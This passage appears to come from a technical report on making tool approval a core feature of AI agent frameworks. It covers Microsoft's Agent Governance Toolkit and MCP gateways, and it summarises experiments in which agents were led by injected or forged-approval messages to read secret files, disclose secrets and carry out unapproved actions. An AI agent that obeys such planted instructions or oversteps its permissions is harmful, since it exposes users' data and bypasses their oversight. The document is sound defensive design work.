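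The drawback of this location is that a model request contains each tool's name and description but not necessarily its server's address. The rules in LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* match tool names against patterns. For example, one rule allows every tool whose name starts with `mcp__github_`. A similar rule for the invoicing server would allow `delete_invoices` as soon as it appeared.

Enforcement outside the model works well for rules that a program can check exactly. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested an outside program that accepted only signed records and limited file deletions to the scope of a signed token. The program rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and none of the 1,350 trials removed a file outside a token's scope. Leong presents this as proof that the checks work as designed, not as a measure of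 resistance to determined attackers. The program couldn't judge whether a permitted deletion was sensible. In 31 of 42 trials, a component with a valid token caused deletions within the token's scope. Similarly, a gateway that permits `export_invoices` can't judge whether a particular export is sensible.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source add-on with controls at both approval points. It scans tool definitions before the model receives them, checks each call against a policy and inspects the results. Microsoft lists adapters for more than 20 frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The toolkit was still in public preview in April 2026, when Microsoft presented the toolkit's MCP features.

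Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* sets out five checks for each call, and the first failure blocks it:

1. The tool must not be on the list of forbidden tools.
2. If there is a list of permitted tools, the tool must be on it.
3. The arguments must not contain a blocked pattern, such as a destructive shell command.
4. The agent must not have used up its allowance of calls.
5. If the tool needs human approval, someone must have given it.

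The toolkit also blocks the call if a check crashes, or if a tool needs approval and the developer has provided no way to ask for it. But an empty list of permitted tools means no restriction, so if a developer sets up the gateway without listing any, it lets the assistant call `export_invoices`. A sample policy for the .NET version, from another Microsoft post, is safer because it denies any call that no rule allows.

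Although Microsoft calls this component a gateway, the tutorial uses it as a library inside the application. The developer's code must submit each tool call to it and follow its decision. It can therefore check calls to `send_mail`, which a network gateway can't, but any call the developer forgets to submit goes unchecked.

#### The scanner and its fingerprints

A separate scanner comes closest to discovery-time approval. It checks tool definitions for hidden instructions, suspicious schemas and names that imitate another server's tools. In .NET, it gives each definition a risk score from 0 to 100. Microsoft suggests, as an example, withholding any tool that scores above 30, but the developer has to write the code that does this.

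The scanner looks for signs of manipulation and does not assess what a tool can do. In Microsoft's first example, a tool described as "Execute arbitrary shell commands" passes as safe. An honestly described `export_invoices` would presumably pass too, and someone would still have to decide whether the assistant should have it. The name check could also cause false alarms. It warns about any name within two edits of a tool name on another server, so it would flag `get_invoice` and `get_invoices` from two honest suppliers.

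The scanner can store hashes of a tool's description and schema and report later changes. The hashes don't cover the tool's annotations, so the scanner misses changes to them. The stored record also doesn't include who approved the tool, for which agent or until when. The scanner supports pinning, but a company that wants complete grants has to add those details.

#### How well it works

Most of the published figures come from Microsoft itself. In its benchmark of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, agents with only written safety instructions broke the policy in 26.67% of cases. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. The figure measures written instructions alone, so it supports enforcing rules outside the prompt but doesn't show how many attacks the toolkit stops. Microsoft also reports that checking a typical policy takes less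 than a millisecond.

Microsoft says the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten risks on a list by the security organisation OWASP, including tool poisoning. The claim about tool poisoning is hard to accept without a detection rate. Shaikh and Montaruli's simpler scanner missed more than half of their attack scenarios.

In an outside evaluation, Kodathala and colleagues rated the toolkit's design for approving single actions the strongest of the third-party designs they tested. The design ties each approval to the complete action and accepts it only once. It doesn't limit how many requests an agent can raise, so the application has to.

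The toolkit checks each call separately. If the policy permits both `export_invoices` and `send_mail`, it won't detect that the assistant is about to mail the exported archive to a stranger. Microsoft plans to add rules for sequences of calls but had not released them as of April.

An add-on also depends on the hooks a framework offers. The toolkit's earlier adapter for the OpenAI Agents SDK wrapped the agent from outside. miyannishar (2026) called this approach fragile in *feat(openai): native RunHooks lifecycle + BaseIntegration inheritance* and replaced it with the SDK's own hooks. So even a company that prefers add-ons benefits when frameworks provide reliable hooks.

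### What developers have asked for

*Three agent frameworks, same missing piece* (SidClaw, 2026) describes three feature requests from the spring of 2026 as independent demand for a check before each tool call. The LangChain request was about verifying an agent's identity, the OpenAI Agents SDK request was about connecting outside policy software, and the CrewAI request was for calls to stop when no policy check is possible.

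The demand is less independent than SidClaw suggests. SidClaw is a vendor in this field, and the OpenAI request came from Imran Siddique, who works on Microsoft's toolkit. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) recommends the toolkit as a companion to Microsoft's agent framework.

Other threads also come from people offering an add-on. In the LangChain forum thread *Feedback wanted*, a developer presents a guard that wraps each tool before the application builds the agent and automatically blocks risky tools, such as those that change a database. The demonstration connects the guard to a real LangGraph library but never runs the agent. Threads like this show that developers who build security tools can't find the hooks they want, but provide little evidence of how many ordinary users want approval.

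The requests are also mainly about tool calls. Even the guard in *Feedback wanted* stops a tool from running but still lets the model see its description. A framework could implement all of these requests and still show the model every tool definition before anyone has read it.

The replies tend to favour optional components. In the LangChain forum thread *What does the security architecture of AI agents actually look like?*, a developer proposed a layer that validates and records actions. Another participant suggested packaging it as middleware, and the developer agreed that this would be the cleanest way. The agent framework DeerFlow also chose middleware. It already had sandboxes and human approval but no fixed rules for tool calls, and DeerFlow's *Guardrails* describes middleware that checks every call against a policy. CrewAI, by contrast, closed several security requests in the spring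 of 2026 and won't add integrity checks for tools, according to the developer guide theorydelta. The vendors that rejected the vulnerability reports likewise placed the responsibility outside the framework.

### Four frameworks with and without checks

If a framework supports approval, an application built on it isn't necessarily protected. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, ran twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All four used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is several generations old. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the unauthorised effect occurred, such as opening a protected file. The table shows the experiments that bear most directly on approval:

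| Attack | Result without a specific check | Result with a configured check |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a summary also asks the agent to read a secret file | All four read the file | Not tested |
| A file link changes after the program has checked it | All four read a private file | Not tested |
| A list of attachments points outside the permitted folder | Not tested | All four blocked it |
| One agent passes an attacker's request to another agent with file access | All four disclosed the secret | All four blocked it |
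| A message falsely claims that a reviewer has approved an action | All four carried out the action | All four blocked it |

The last two rows are the most useful because they compare the same attack with and without a check. For the false approval, the check was a separate reviewer that produced a structured record of the permitted action, the file name and the request's identifier. A coordinating program compared these fields before anything ran. Without the check, a sentence claiming approval was enough for the action to run. This is a good reason to store grants in software and never rely on a statement in the model's context.

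In another experiment, the researchers tried to make each agent delete a directory with shell commands. No directory was deleted, but the reasons differed. In LangChain, the model adopted the malicious instructions, and the configured approval pause stopped the commands. In the other three frameworks, the agent resisted the instructions. The intact directories alone therefore don't show which applications had a working control.

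The researchers added their own code to the protected versions, so the results apply to those configurations and not to what a developer gets by default. The attacks came through user requests, files, memory and messages between agents, and none used a poisoned tool definition. The study therefore supports enforcement in software but doesn't test approval at discovery.

### Dividing the work

The strongest argument for making approval a core primitive is that developers don't have to remember to add it. A core primitive covers every server the framework connects to, withholds new tools by default, and retains each tool's origin. The middleware described above protects only the applications whose developers install it, and those developers are probably the ones who are already careful.

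Add-ons suit an organisation better than they suit a single developer. Suppose a company has assistants built on LangChain, CrewAI and Pydantic AI. Its security team would maintain three sets of grants if each framework had its own approval system, but only one with a gateway. If the team learns that attackers have taken over the invoicing company's server, it can block the server for every assistant at once, without waiting for three development teams to release updates. Individual developers also can't bypass the gateway, as long as the network blocks direct connections. The application's own functions still run as before.

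These advantages can be combined. In the design above, the framework only requires that a decision exists. The `decide` function can query the company's central service, which holds the policy and the grants for all the company's assistants. If the service doesn't respond, the framework withholds the tool. A gateway can then repeat the check for outside servers, in case a developer has supplied a `decide` function that approves everything. GitLab's rules are a sensible model for combining the two levels. A GitLab project must be at least as strict as its parent group.

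A company that can't change its frameworks can start with a gateway for outside MCP servers, since they supply the tool definitions that most need review. A solo developer is unlikely to set up a gateway and would benefit more from a safe default in the framework.

### The cost of requiring approval

#### Existing programs

A framework that suddenly required approval would break every application that connects to a server without an approval step. Its developers could introduce the change in stages, with one release that prints a warning for each unapproved tool and a later one that withholds those tools. They could also provide a command that records grants for all the tools an application currently uses. This would keep existing applications running and detect later changes to the tools, but it would also approve any tool definition that was already malicious.

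Many developers would probably choose the setting that approves everything, especially if sample code used it. The requirement would then protect fewer applications than you would expect from a default, but companies could still search for that setting and forbid it.

#### Runs with nobody watching

The agent that reconciles invoices every night can't ask Maria about a new tool at 1 a.m. It can work with existing grants, leave out anything new and queue the request for the morning. For agents that carry out authorised security tests, OpenAI similarly advises that the application block an action if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

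A lapsed approval can cause lost work. If the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the description of `get_invoice` at midnight, the approval lapses and the agent can't read any invoices. Worse, the agent might continue with the remaining tools and report the invoices as missing. The application should list the tools each job requires. If one of them lacks a valid grant, the job shouldn't start, and the software should alert someone.

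#### Startup and prompt caches

An automatic check adds almost no delay at startup, as Shaikh and Montaruli argue. The delay is noticeable only when a person has to review something.

A less obvious cost comes from losing the discount for cached prompts. Model suppliers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it is identical to one they recently processed. Tool definitions come near the beginning, so changing one can make everything after it count as new. If a conversation has reached 30,000 tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill) and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the input for the first request after the change costs about as much as the input for ten cached requests.

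A supplier's edit has this effect with or without approval. But approval can double it, because the tool list changes once when the host removes the old definition and again when it adds the new one. To avoid this, the host could leave the old, approved text in place until the session ends and refuse calls to the tool in the meantime. The model might then waste a few steps on refused calls. The host shouldn't keep the old text if someone revoked its approval because it was malicious.

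#### Tools that the agent finds during a run

Some agents have access to thousands of tools and search for suitable ones as they work. *Feedback wanted* reports a comment that a guard at the tool registry is clean but becomes tricky when tools change dynamically. A host can deal with this in two ways.

The search index can be limited to approved tools. The agent then never finds an unapproved tool or has to wait for approval, but someone has to review the whole catalogue first. At ten minutes per definition, reviewing 5,000 tools would take more than 800 hours.

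Alternatively, the host can search the full catalogue and ask a person to approve any unapproved result before showing it to the model. People then review only the tools that some task needs, and they know what the user has asked for, unlike reviewers at ordinary discovery. However, the task has to wait for the decision, and an unattended agent has to do without the tool.

In both cases, the search results need the same protection as the tool list. A short preview of a description can contain instructions to the model, so the host should treat showing a preview as exposing the model to the tool. If the model supplier runs the search, the host should remove unapproved tools before sending the catalogue, because the supplier's software then chooses which definitions the model receives.

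#### Sub-agents

An agent can delegate part of a task to another agent. The invoicing assistant, for example, might ask a sub-agent to write and send the mail to the accountant. If the sub-agent automatically received all of the assistant's tools, Maria's grant for one agent would extend to agents she had never considered. If it received none, someone would have to approve tools for every sub-agent the assistant creates.

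A CrewAI forum post, *Cookbook request*, describes a compromise in which the helper's permissions are a strict subset of those of the agent that delegates the work:

*P*<sub>helper</sub> ⊂ *P*<sub>parent</sub>

If a helper agent tries to exceed its permissions, the software blocks the call and revokes the permissions of that helper and any agents below it. This limits the damage from a compromised helper, but a single accidental violation can also stop a whole branch of the task.

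The subset rule can conflict with a sensible separation of tools. It may be safer if the assistant can read invoices but not send mail, and the helper can send mail but not read the invoicing company's definitions. But under the rule, the helper can have `send_mail` only if the assistant has it too. If the grant separated permission to delegate a tool from permission to call it, the assistant could pass on `send_mail` without being able to call it.

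Someone reviewing the email may also want to know who authorized it. *Simple cryptographic provenance for who authorized what in LangGraph multi-agent graphs* (2026), a LangChain forum post, proposes a token that a person signs once. Each agent adds an entry to it when handing over work or calling a tool, so anyone with the token can trace an action back to the original approval.

Neither the subset rule nor the token stops malicious instructions from travelling in messages between agents. Lazer and colleagues gave a hidden instruction to a component that could only decode text. The program passed the decoded text to a second component, which could create files. In three of the four frameworks, the second component created the attacker's file, and in LangChain it created one under the wrong name because of a decoding error. A poisoned definition of `export_invoices` could similarly affect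 the assistant's message to its helper. The approval request for the helper's email should therefore name the invoicing company, even though the helper never received any of the company's tools.
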